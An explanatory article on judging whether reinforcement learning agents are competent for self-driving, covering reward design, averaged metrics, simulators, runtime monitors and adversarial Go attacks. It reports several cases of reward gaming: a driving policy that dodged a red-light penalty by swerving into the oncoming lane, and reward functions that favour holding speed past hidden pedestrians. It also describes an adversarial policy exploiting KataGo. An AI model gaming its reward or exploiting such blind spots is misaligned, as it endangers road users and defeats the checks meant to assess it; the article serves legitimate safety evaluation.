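# Judging whether reinforcement learning agents are competent enough for safety-critical use such as self-driving

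## What is being assessed, and what is being decided?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a number that scores the result, and repeats, often millions of times. Researchers have trained such agents to play board games and video games at or above the level of human experts, and some have used them in industry. Driving also seems suited to reinforcement learning, since it is a long chain of decisions whose results often show only later.

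Competence assessment is any procedure that identifies where an agent meets a stated standard, where it does not, and how certain anyone can be of either. It matters most where a mistake can kill. A company that has trained an agent to drive usually has a test result, most often an average score, and somebody has to use that result to decide whether the agent should drive on the road. How well the score supports that decision depends first on what it measures.

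### Rewards, returns and policies

The usual mathematical description of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. For a car, the state might include the car's speed and position and those of nearby road users, and an action might be a steering angle and a pedal position. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action.

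The return is the total reward over an episode (one drive, say), with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. Traffic is partly random, so one policy earns different returns on different drives, and training therefore aims at the expected return, which is the average over all the drives that could happen. The value function gives that average for each starting state:

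$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The optimal policy is the one with the highest value. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the policy and the value function, and training adjusts the networks' parameters (Sequeira and Gervasio, *IXDRL*, 2023).

Suppose a car approaches a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. The agent decides once a second, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the designer has set a reward of −1 for each second on the way, +20 for getting past and −100 for hitting someone. If the car holds its speed, it gets two seconds of penalty and then the +20, for a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 20 = 14.3. If it slows down, it gets four seconds of penalty before the +20, for a return of about 9.7, assuming the slow car never hits anyone. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the fast car, the collision happens at the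 second time step and the return is −1 − 90 = −91. If this happens with probability *p*, the expected return of holding speed is 14.3 − 105.3*p*, which is higher than 9.7 as long as *p* is below about 4.4%. Under these numbers, the optimal policy is to hold speed even if the car hits a pedestrian on one pass in thirty.

The error here is in the numbers the designer chose, not in the learning algorithm, and a test that reports only the average return will not reveal it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend much the same calculation as a check on any reward function. They find the risk at which two courses of action have the same expected return, and compare it with the risk people would accept. They applied eight such checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the reward functions failed the first three,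 which include this one. In 13 of the 19, the reward function also rewarded habits, such as keeping near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, that usually go with good driving but can be wrong when a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably at the kerb.

According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest safety term in this literature gives a penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Under this term, a drive with many near misses but no collision gets the same safety score as a careful drive.

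### Performance and competence

An agent's performance is its score on a test, while its competence is the range of tasks and conditions in which it meets a stated standard. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) defines competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects from an agent if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard. It uses "skills" for general capabilities and "behaviours" for what the evaluator observes on particular tasks.

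Under this definition, an agent is competent only relative to a standard that somebody sets, such as a maximum journey time or a minimum reward. The finding holds for the context in which the agent worked, including its hardware and surroundings. The evaluator can be a user, the designer, a separate program or the agent itself. Israelsen and colleagues show why context matters with two descriptions of a delivery drone. The first is that it flies long distances safely in rough weather. The second is that it operates safely over 5 miles with a 2 kg load, at 25 knots, below 500 feet, in winds under 10 knots. Only the second is specific enough for a dispatcher to decide whether to send the drone out on a windy day. For a car, the equivalent is a list of operating conditions, such as night rain or a stopped school bus, with a separate failure rate for each.

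They also separate what an agent achieves from how it achieves it. A car that runs two red lights but reaches its destination on time meets the standard for what it achieves but not for how it drives.

An agent's score can improve while the agent remains well short of any standard. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compares several reward functions for a driving agent. In the densest traffic, the agent's collision rate was 38.8% with the full, risk-aware version, compared with 61.9% and 62.7% with two less complete versions. That is a clear gain for reward design, and the paper concludes that rewards of this kind suit real-world driving. But the collision rate still disqualifies the agent, since nobody would write a road standard that tolerates it.

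Cognitive scientists use "competence" and "performance" differently from engineers. Following Noam Chomsky (1965), they use competence to mean the knowledge inside a system and performance to mean the behaviour it produces. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who cheats and performs well without competence, and a nervous student who may fail despite having it. The engineering sense of competence doesn't refer to inner knowledge, but test results can still mislead in both directions. A poor result, for example, may reflect a badly built test.

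### Why a short driving test works for people

Driving examiners infer a lot about a learner from a short test. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Solving AI's (over)confidence problem*, aerospace engineer Eric Frew says the test covers a handful of situations and some book knowledge, after which society trusts the new driver to reason behind the wheel.

The inference from a driving test works because the examiner already knows a lot about people, including that the abilities the test samples come with others it leaves out. A seventeen-year-old who can merge onto a main road has also spent years learning that children run after balls and that ice is slippery. Licensing law relies on this by setting a minimum age, so a twelve-year-old cannot get a licence however well they do on the test.

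There are no grounds to assume that a trained policy has the same bundle of abilities. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the general point in his essay *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He wrote that chess programs beat every human player but cannot explain a move or teach the game as a human player can. Image software has improved a lot since then, but observers can make the mistake he describes however good the software is. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he states as a rule that people who see a system do one task immediately estimate its general competence at related tasks, and that their estimate is usually far too high. He offers this as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, without measurements.

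Israelsen and colleagues explain that designers have limited time and computing power, so they build an agent on assumptions and leave out some factors that will matter in use. In reinforcement learning, the choice of training data is one of those assumptions. While the assumptions hold, the agent should do about as well as its designers intended. When one fails, the chance of success falls, often drastically. For road vehicles, the assumptions are most likely to fail in rare events. Feng Guo, a data scientist, observes in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) that the large data sets used in training do not necessarily cover rare corner cases comprehensively.

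Engineers can test a reinforcement learning agent more extensively than a human driver, because they can freeze its policy and run it through thousands of simulated roads. Guo's group argues that a fairly small set of test cases could represent a wide variety of traffic, provided that testers pick the cases systematically from records of real driving. The dispute over a "driver's test" for machines is therefore mostly about how to select the cases and how much a pass lets anyone infer about situations the test didn't cover.

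### Agents that report their own competence

Much of the research on this question began by asking whether the agent itself could report what it is able to do. In 2015 work by Hutchins and colleagues, experts assigned a machine's self-confidence values by hand for each scenario it might meet. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes how to compute such values automatically from information the agent already has from setting up and solving its task.

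The subject became a funded field in January 2019, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning program. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that the program was planned as three years of research and one year of demonstration. DARPA's announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy in those conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

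The example shows that a single score omits how much experience it is based on. Uncertainty that comes from lack of experience, and that more data could reduce, is called epistemic uncertainty. The rider learns which car is better, but a regulator would ask whether either car is good enough. A car that mistakes one person in ten for an object, or the reverse, may be unfit to drive at night even if it is better than its rival. The accuracy figures also measure how well each car recognises what is in front of it, which is only part of driving.

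According to DARPA's *CAML*, the programme, now complete, also aimed to help operators decide how much autonomy to grant a machine. It funded Sequeira and Gervasio's work on inspecting trained agents and a $3.9 million project, with Colorado among the partners, on machines able to judge whether they can do a task. Most of this research used drones and games. For instance, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) built a surveillance drone agent that reports its confidence in a given task, described in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The methods may well transfer to cars, but the programme's rainy-night example is not evidence that they do.

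DARPA also asked its researchers for ways to check the competence reports. Israelsen and colleagues list four properties to measure: whether a report covers every influence on competence, whether it describes each one's effect correctly, whether it predicts competence levels accurately, and whether the agent then performs at the stated level. These are sensible demands of any assessment, whoever carries it out.

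### The decision and the people who take it

On a public road, an automated driving system drives the vehicle. This system is all the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, and it may or may not include a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Such a policy can do well in simulation without any test of the sensors or brakes. If the whole vehicle has a good record, that record does not show which components were responsible.

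Whether the candidate is a policy or a whole system, the people in charge have five options.

- They can deploy it without special limits.
- They can deploy it only in some conditions. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate make up its operational design domain.
- They can deploy it under supervision, with a person ready to step in.
- They can train it further and test again.
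- They can refuse.

Restricted use is normal for cars without a human driver. Level 4 vehicles, which need nobody ready to take over, operate only inside a specific domain, and The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* notes that this usually means far fewer unusual situations. Guo warns that because companies start where driving is safest, their early records have a selection bias and are weaker evidence about harder places, which matters when an operator wants to expand.

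Human supervision adds a component that needs its own assessment. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a US House subcommittee that partly automated cars with poor driver monitoring and badly designed interfaces are prone to causing injury and death. Supervision also makes the agent's competence harder to judge, because crash statistics omit failures that an attentive human corrects in time. Further training complicates assessment too, because it produces a new policy that earlier test results don't describe.

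Three parties make these decisions, each with different access to the agent. The developer has the most access and can inspect the learned networks, replay any test and change the reward. It decides whether to train the agent further or offer it for use. Tools such as the one by Sequeira and Gervasio need this level of access and are meant for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning.

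A fleet operator decides where and when the vehicles run. It knows its streets and customers but usually doesn't know the vehicles' technical design. Israelsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a dispatcher in charge of a self-driving delivery truck, who has limited information and can only approve a run or abort it before it starts. The dispatcher needs an assessment of how the truck is likely to perform in that night's conditions, and a table of average returns is almost useless for that.

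The regulator can forbid deployment or attach conditions to it, often with the least information of the three. Fortune (2024) reported that the United States relied on companies to certify themselves, while Europe and China already had basic third-party tests. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the closest thing to an American test standard at the time was California's requirement for yearly reports of how often human drivers had to take control. These counts cover the whole system together with its safety driver, so a regulator cannot use them to judge a learned policy inside it.

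No assessment before deployment covers everything, so developers add protection for conditions outside the tested range. One such protection is a runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the agent in operation and triggers a safe response when a limit is reached. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested one part of such a monitor in a simulated delivery task. It makes a fast statistical comparison of the agent's observations with its model's predictions and triggers a new assessment when they diverge. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) also requires a warning signal before reliability falls, and proposes that the system respond by abstaining or deferring to a human.

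A moving car cannot simply abstain when its driving system cannot continue. It needs a fallback, an action that brings it to a safer state, such as pulling over and stopping. The developer can then set all this out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One branch of the argument would claim that the policy can handle rain at night. Separate branches, with their own evidence, would need to show that the monitor detects when the policy can't handle it and that the car can still stop safely.

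## Where is reinforcement learning used in self-driving?

A self-driving car is at most partly a reinforcement learning agent. Its software must turn sensor signals into a description of the surroundings (perception), predict what other road users will do, choose a path (planning), and convert the path into steering and braking. Reinforcement learning is used mostly for planning, and the trial and error takes place in a simulator. The developer then tests the resulting network and installs it in the car. Some companies instead use a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera images into driving commands, and reinforcement learning may be one stage of its training.

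### Possible roles

A policy can learn to drive entirely in simulation, starting with no driving skill and no human examples. Everything it learns about good driving then comes from the reward function and the simulated world.

Another approach starts with imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict what human drivers did in recorded situations. But small errors carry the car into situations that the recordings don't cover. Reinforcement learning can correct this, because it trains the policy on the results of its own actions and penalizes the bad ones.

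Developers can apply the same correction to a vision-language-action model, a large network that has learned from images and text and also produces driving actions. The model proposes several paths for a scene, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring paths more likely. But a large model in a car isn't necessarily trained this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vision-language model that the company fine-tuned on its driving data to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, and this kind of fine-tuning needs no reward.

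Reinforcement learning can also train the simulated traffic around the car. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the truck developer PlusAI, fills a simulator with learned drivers and makes their goals conflict, for instance by ordering 60% of them to change lanes at once. These drivers never control a real vehicle, but their faults can still affect how the truck drives on the road, because its policy learns from the situations they create.

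### Adding rewards to imitation

Waymo's researchers published an early large-scale test of imitation combined with reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained the policy to maximise a weighted sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

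The left-hand term is the expected return. The right-hand term grows as the policy gives more probability to the action *a* that the human driver took in situation *s* of the recorded data *D*, and λ sets how much imitation counts. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, while the reward has most of the influence in rare ones. The reward function only penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge, so the policy had to learn everything else about good driving from imitation.

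The team ranked the test segments by a classifier's estimate of how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in each. A failure meant a collision or leaving the road. Every method did best when trained on the hardest tenth of the data, and the table gives those results. "Route progress" compares the distance a policy covered with the distance the human driver covered.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Route progress, all segments |
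|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation practised in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the best imitation policy, or roughly 31 times against 50 in about 1,200 segments. Over all segments, the combined policy was no safer than the best imitation policy and covered less of the route. The reward function did not reward progress. In a further experiment, adding a small progress reward recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

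The other vehicles were recordings, so they could not react to the car. Of 40 failures of the combined policy that the team classified, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car had left its recorded path. For the best imitation policy, the count was 6 out of 40. Some of the measured failures are therefore artifacts of the simulator, since a real driver might have braked. The study is evidence that rewards can help where human examples are scarce, but it tested a research model, and its failure rates do not describe Waymo's taxis.

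### Driving learned from self-play

Researchers at Apple trained a driving agent without human recordings (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). They used self-play, in which an agent trains among copies of itself, as game programs have done for chess and Go. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 at a time. Each road user had its own randomly drawn reward weights, so some drove cautiously and others were likely to run red lights. None could observe the others' weights or destinations. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

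The policy then beat the best specialised programs on three outside benchmarks without further training. On one, which used recorded Waymo traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers attributed all but five to the benchmark, for example because a simulated car had swerved into theirs or the scenario began with a collision already under way. They published videos of the collisions, but they judged fault themselves.

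In the best-known result, the agents averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents. The paper gives about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, but the two figures are not comparable. For the agents' test, the researchers set every road user to put safety first, reduced the random disturbances in the vehicles' motion, and let the agents act more often than in training. The 17.5 years therefore measure how well careful copies of one policy avoid incidents with one another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present this as evidence of a robust traffic simulator, and they write that claims about the physical world must wait until someone transfers such policies to it.

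Their simulator also left out most of perception. The agents received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users directly, with some noise and missing information, instead of detecting them in camera images. All training used variations of eight synthetic maps. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes a rival method, adds that Gigaflow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all shared one motion model, although pedestrians can stop and turn in ways that vehicles can't.

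It is also unclear how much of the success is due to self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared two versions of a driving policy, one that controlled only the test car and one that also controlled up to ten other vehicles. The self-play version had no consistent advantage, despite having twice as many training updates.

### The gap between simulator and road

Every simulator differs from real roads, and the differences matter particularly in reinforcement learning. An agent that practises for billions of kilometres is likely to find any simulator error that raises its reward, and what it learns from that error is useless or dangerous outside the simulator.

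A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia ran into several of these problems while trying to build a self-play policy for a real car in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Apple's method on a detailed map of Tartu. Their two policies scored about 30 out of 100 on the main test in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, while Apple's scored 93. The Tartu networks were a tenth of the size of Apple's and trained on 57 and 630 simulated years of driving instead of 9,500, so the result does not refute Apple's and is more useful as a record of how such policies fail.

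The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized the policy for crossing it. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line. This behavior accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the group reviewed. Most of the others arose because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently.

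Early agents also took bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the group limited tyre grip. The policies made no meaningful progress in the CARLA simulator until the group varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the policy the values. This technique, called domain randomisation, trains a policy to handle a range of vehicles in the hope that the real one falls within it. A policy can fail when it is moved from one simulator to another, so a good score in one simulator is weak evidence that it will drive well on real roads.

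The behaviour of human drivers is harder to randomise than the properties of tyres. The group staged 63 encounters between two cars driven by copies of the policy, one on a main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. When the group hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The copies had learned to avoid each other in a way that had little to do with the traffic rule. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait, so a policy that relies on being let through could cause a crash. In another test, the policy drove across in front of a walking pedestrian in 15% of scenarios.

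*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and proposes rewarding the agent for staying close to a model of human driving. The usual success measures can miss the problem. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites earlier self-play agents that reached their goals in over 99% of Waymo scenarios with few collisions, but an agent can take someone else's turn and still reach its goal.

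Perception is another gap. Sisask and colleagues gave their policy perfect knowledge of every nearby object, which they call a fundamental limitation because real detectors make errors and walls hide people. Training on camera images would help, but producing them slows the simulator. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a compromise that uses simplified images. It trains the image-based network with a method related to imitation rather than with reinforcement learning, which needs more experience.

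Companies are also building simulators that generate realistic sensor data. Waymo (2026) describes one that produces camera and lidar images and can show a car driving the wrong way down the road. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the developer Waabi reports that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism in its own paired tests, while Waymo cites internal benchmarks. Both companies evaluated their own simulators, and an average realism score may not reflect the rare situations in which a policy most needs training.

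### What developers say about their own systems

Developers have said that they use reinforcement learning, but usually without enough detail to judge how much it contributes. Outsiders have not verified the company claims below.

Waymo wrote in 2025 that it trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in simulation, with help from an evaluation model called the Critic. It trains small "student" models to reproduce the behaviour of large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car. An assessor would therefore need test results for the student, because it is a different network from the teacher. According to the same post, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. They could therefore share the same weaknesses, and the Critic might miss some of the driving software's mistakes as a result.

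Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also describes using reinforcement learning in the onboard validation layer, a runtime monitor that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. Reinforcement learning therefore helps both to choose a path and to check it.

In its notes for a June 2026 release of its supervised driving software, Tesla said an upgraded reinforcement learning stage improved driving in a "wide variety" of scenarios (notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11*, 2026). For the next major version, in November, Tesla claimed a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions" and credited a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes images. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the company has not defined a critical intervention or stated what it measured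 the improvement against. Even if accurate, the claim is more about perception than reinforcement learning. The software still requires a driver to watch the road.

PlusAI claims that self-play is taking its trucks' safety beyond human capability, but it also says that a learning system is not a safety case on its own. A separate layer called Guardrails screens the paths the policy proposes.

A car described as "learning" may or may not use reinforcement learning. The title of a Claims Journal article about a London start-up, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), would fit imitation learning equally well.

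### A competent component in an incompetent system

The policy is only one component of the car, so its score can differ greatly from the car's. Suppose a car has 10,000 encounters with pedestrians who are about to cross. Perception misses the pedestrian in 100 of them, and the car drives on. In the other 9,900, the policy wrongly drives on 10 times. A safety layer that uses the same list of detected objects stops 9 of those 10 errors but none of the 100, because the missed pedestrians are not on the list. The car therefore wrongly drives on 101 times, although the policy made only 10 errors.

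With these invented figures, the policy fails about once in 1,000 encounters when it has correct information, which might well meet its standard. But the car fails 101 times in 10,000, or about once in 100. Even if further reinforcement learning made the policy perfect, it would only reduce the 101 failures to 100.

A safety layer is most useful when it does not depend on the same perception as the policy. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but it wrote in an earlier post that the objects and road features produced by its main model make validation in the car possible. This suggests that at least some perception errors could affect both the policy and the validation layer.

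A safety layer that blocks some of the policy's errors also affects how test results should be interpreted. The policy may look worse when tested alone than the car does with the layer running, and a car with a good record may still have a policy that the layer corrects every few minutes. Retraining the policy can also make the layer less effective. If the layer caught 90% of the old policy's errors, it may catch a smaller share of the new policy's, since training may have removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. A layer that itself relies on reinforcement learning needs its own competence assessment.

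End-to-end networks are harder to divide up in this way. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single such system is risky because even the best models sometimes make things up. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that take the end-to-end approach. Still, if perception and planning share one network, an assessor may have no list of detected objects to compare with what was actually on the road. With a modular car, the assessor can ask the developer to record what the perception system detected, what action the policy output, and whether the safety layer intervened, and can then attribute each failure to the component that caused it.

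## Why can a good average hide dangerous weaknesses?

After attributing each failure to a component, an assessor usually divides the number of failures by the number of test episodes to get an average. Two agents with nearly the same average can fail in very different places.

Suppose that 99% of a car's episodes are ordinary and 1% are of a rare kind, such as a junction where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Agent A fails in 0.01% of the ordinary episodes and 10% of the rare ones. Agent B fails in 0.1% of both. Over a million episodes, the expected counts are:

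| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 990,000 ordinary episodes | 99 | 990 |
| Failures in 10,000 rare episodes | 1,000 | 10 |
| All failures | 1,099 | 1,000 |

Overall, A fails in 0.11% of episodes and B in 0.10%. In a test of 10,000 episodes, A would fail about 11 times and B about 10, and chance could easily reverse that order. Their expected returns are also close. If the reward is −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, they are −0.0011 and −0.0010. But at the hand-directed junctions, A fails one time in ten, 100 times as often as B.

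The overall rate is a weighted sum,

$$\bar f = \sum_c w_c f_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of episodes in condition *c* and $f_c$ is the failure rate there. When $w_c$ is small, $f_c$ can be very high without moving the sum much.

### Conditional value at risk

One response is to ignore most of the outcomes and average only the bad ones. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it for a score *X* as

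$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$, the value at risk, is the score that marks off the lowest fraction α of outcomes.

This measure helps when the behavior that gives a policy a good average also causes a few terrible results. Suppose a car approaches a parked van, and a pedestrian steps out on 1% of passes. Holding speed has the higher expected return, about 13.2 against 9.7 for slowing down. But in the worst 1% of passes, holding speed returns −91, while slowing down still returns 9.7.

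This measure doesn't help with agents A and B. Suppose a failure has a cost of 1 and a success has a cost of 0. The worst 1% of a million episodes is 10,000 episodes, and the calculation uses exactly that many even though many episodes tie at zero cost. For A, these are all 1,099 failures and 8,901 successes, so the mean cost is about 0.11. B has 1,000 failures, so its mean cost is 0.10. These are just the two agents' overall averages multiplied by 100. Using the worst 0.1% doesn't help either, because those episodes are all failures for both agents and the mean cost is 1 for each.

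The measure fails here because it sorts episodes by how badly they ended, and every failure in the example is equally bad. The agents differ in where they fail, which the assessor can find only by sorting the episodes by operating condition. A test of 10,000 episodes would include about 100 hand-directed junctions. Agent A would fail at about ten of them and agent B most likely at none, so even this modest test would reveal the difference.

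It would do so only if somebody had thought to label those junctions. If the testers sorted the episodes by weather instead, and if police officers direct traffic equally often in rain and sunshine, every row of the table would again show about 0.11% for A and 0.10% for B. When a simulated delivery vehicle passed on average but struggled near obstacles, the weakness was fairly easy to find, because "near an obstacle" is an obvious condition to check. A stopped school bus is also easy to name, but a tester has to think of separating it from other stopped vehicles.

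### Reliability as a separate measurement

Reinforcement learning researchers have usually compared algorithms by mean or median scores. Chan and colleagues proposed measuring reliability separately, by how widely the scores spread and how bad the worst ones are. They applied both measures to changes during a training run, differences between training runs, and repeated trials of one finished policy. The repeated trials are the most relevant to deciding whether to deploy a policy.

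The researchers trained five standard algorithms on simulated robot control tasks, 30 times per task, and gave each finished policy 30 trials. Two algorithms, SAC and TD3, had the best median scores during training, but their finished policies ranked relatively poorly on both reliability measures. On 60 Atari video games, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The rankings also changed somewhat from task to task, so the researchers recommend looking at each environment separately.

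These tests can expose an erratic algorithm but not rare failures. A policy that fails once in a thousand episodes would complete 30 trials without failing about 97% of the time.

Researchers also often train an algorithm too few times to know how good it is. Training starts from random values and involves random choices, so two runs of the same program produce different policies. In 2021, researchers usually did three to ten runs per task. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median scores varied so much that the published ranking of some algorithms was probably wrong. The team estimated that reliable medians would need 50 to 100 runs, too many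 for most research projects.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a range of plausible values instead of a single number, along with a curve showing the share of runs above each possible score. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This helps researchers compare algorithms using only a few runs, but it is a poor summary for a safety assessor, who would want to look first at the worst quarter. The median can also hide failures because, as they point out, an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the tasks without affecting its median.

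The problem persists. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran SAC and PPO, two of Chan's five algorithms, 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. They warn that readers often mistake a confidence interval for a measure of spread. The interval shows how precisely researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they add runs, even if results vary just as much from run to run.

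The standard deviation can mislead as well. On a task in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores around zero, and the usual band of one standard deviation either side of the mean did not include them. In a hypothetical case where 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation about 367, so the band runs from 193 to 927. A reader who sees only the band would not know that 30% of the runs learned nothing.

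Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the range of possible scores. This would reveal the failed pendulum runs, though it omits the worst 5%. Their scores also average over all of training, so they describe the learning process more than the finished policy. Because runs can differ this much, a developer who repeats the training with a new random start has to test the result again.

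### The Go programs that lost to a weak player

Programs that play the board game Go are a hard test for the idea that a high enough average makes a system safe. They beat the best humans by a wide margin, and they learned by playing against themselves, which ought to expose weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not inspect its internals, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

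The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. KataGo normally examines many future positions before each move. When it examined 4,096, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When it examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

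The program that beat KataGo played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

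KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. After more training against the repaired program, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same group, tested three stronger defences. The first was KataGo's own repair, with more than twice as much of the special training. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning trick and the program then trained against it. The third was a new Go program built on a different type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame.

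| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's repair, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's repair, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
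| Different type of network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks, and one new attack hardly worked once the defended program searched further ahead, as the 4% result shows. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting against any one fixed attack takes little computation. But a program that had learned to handle one kind of ring would still lose to a ring of another shape, although people see little difference between them. Similarly, a car that passes a test on a failure its developer has repaired may still fail in variants of that situation, so the test would need to include new ones.

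The Go results apply only partly to driving. The adversary steered every game towards KataGo's weakness, whereas other road users rarely try to make a car crash. The weakness almost never came up in ordinary play, so KataGo's average described ordinary play accurately. Wang and colleagues mention autonomous vehicles as a place where similar failures could be disastrous, but they did not test any. Self-play is a closer link between Go and driving. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause of the weakness and name self-play as a likely one, because an agent that meets only copies of itself may never explore certain situations. Apple's simulated drivers also learned through self-play, though with varied goals and driving styles, and it is not known whether they have a comparable weakness.

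### Capable agents with the wrong goal

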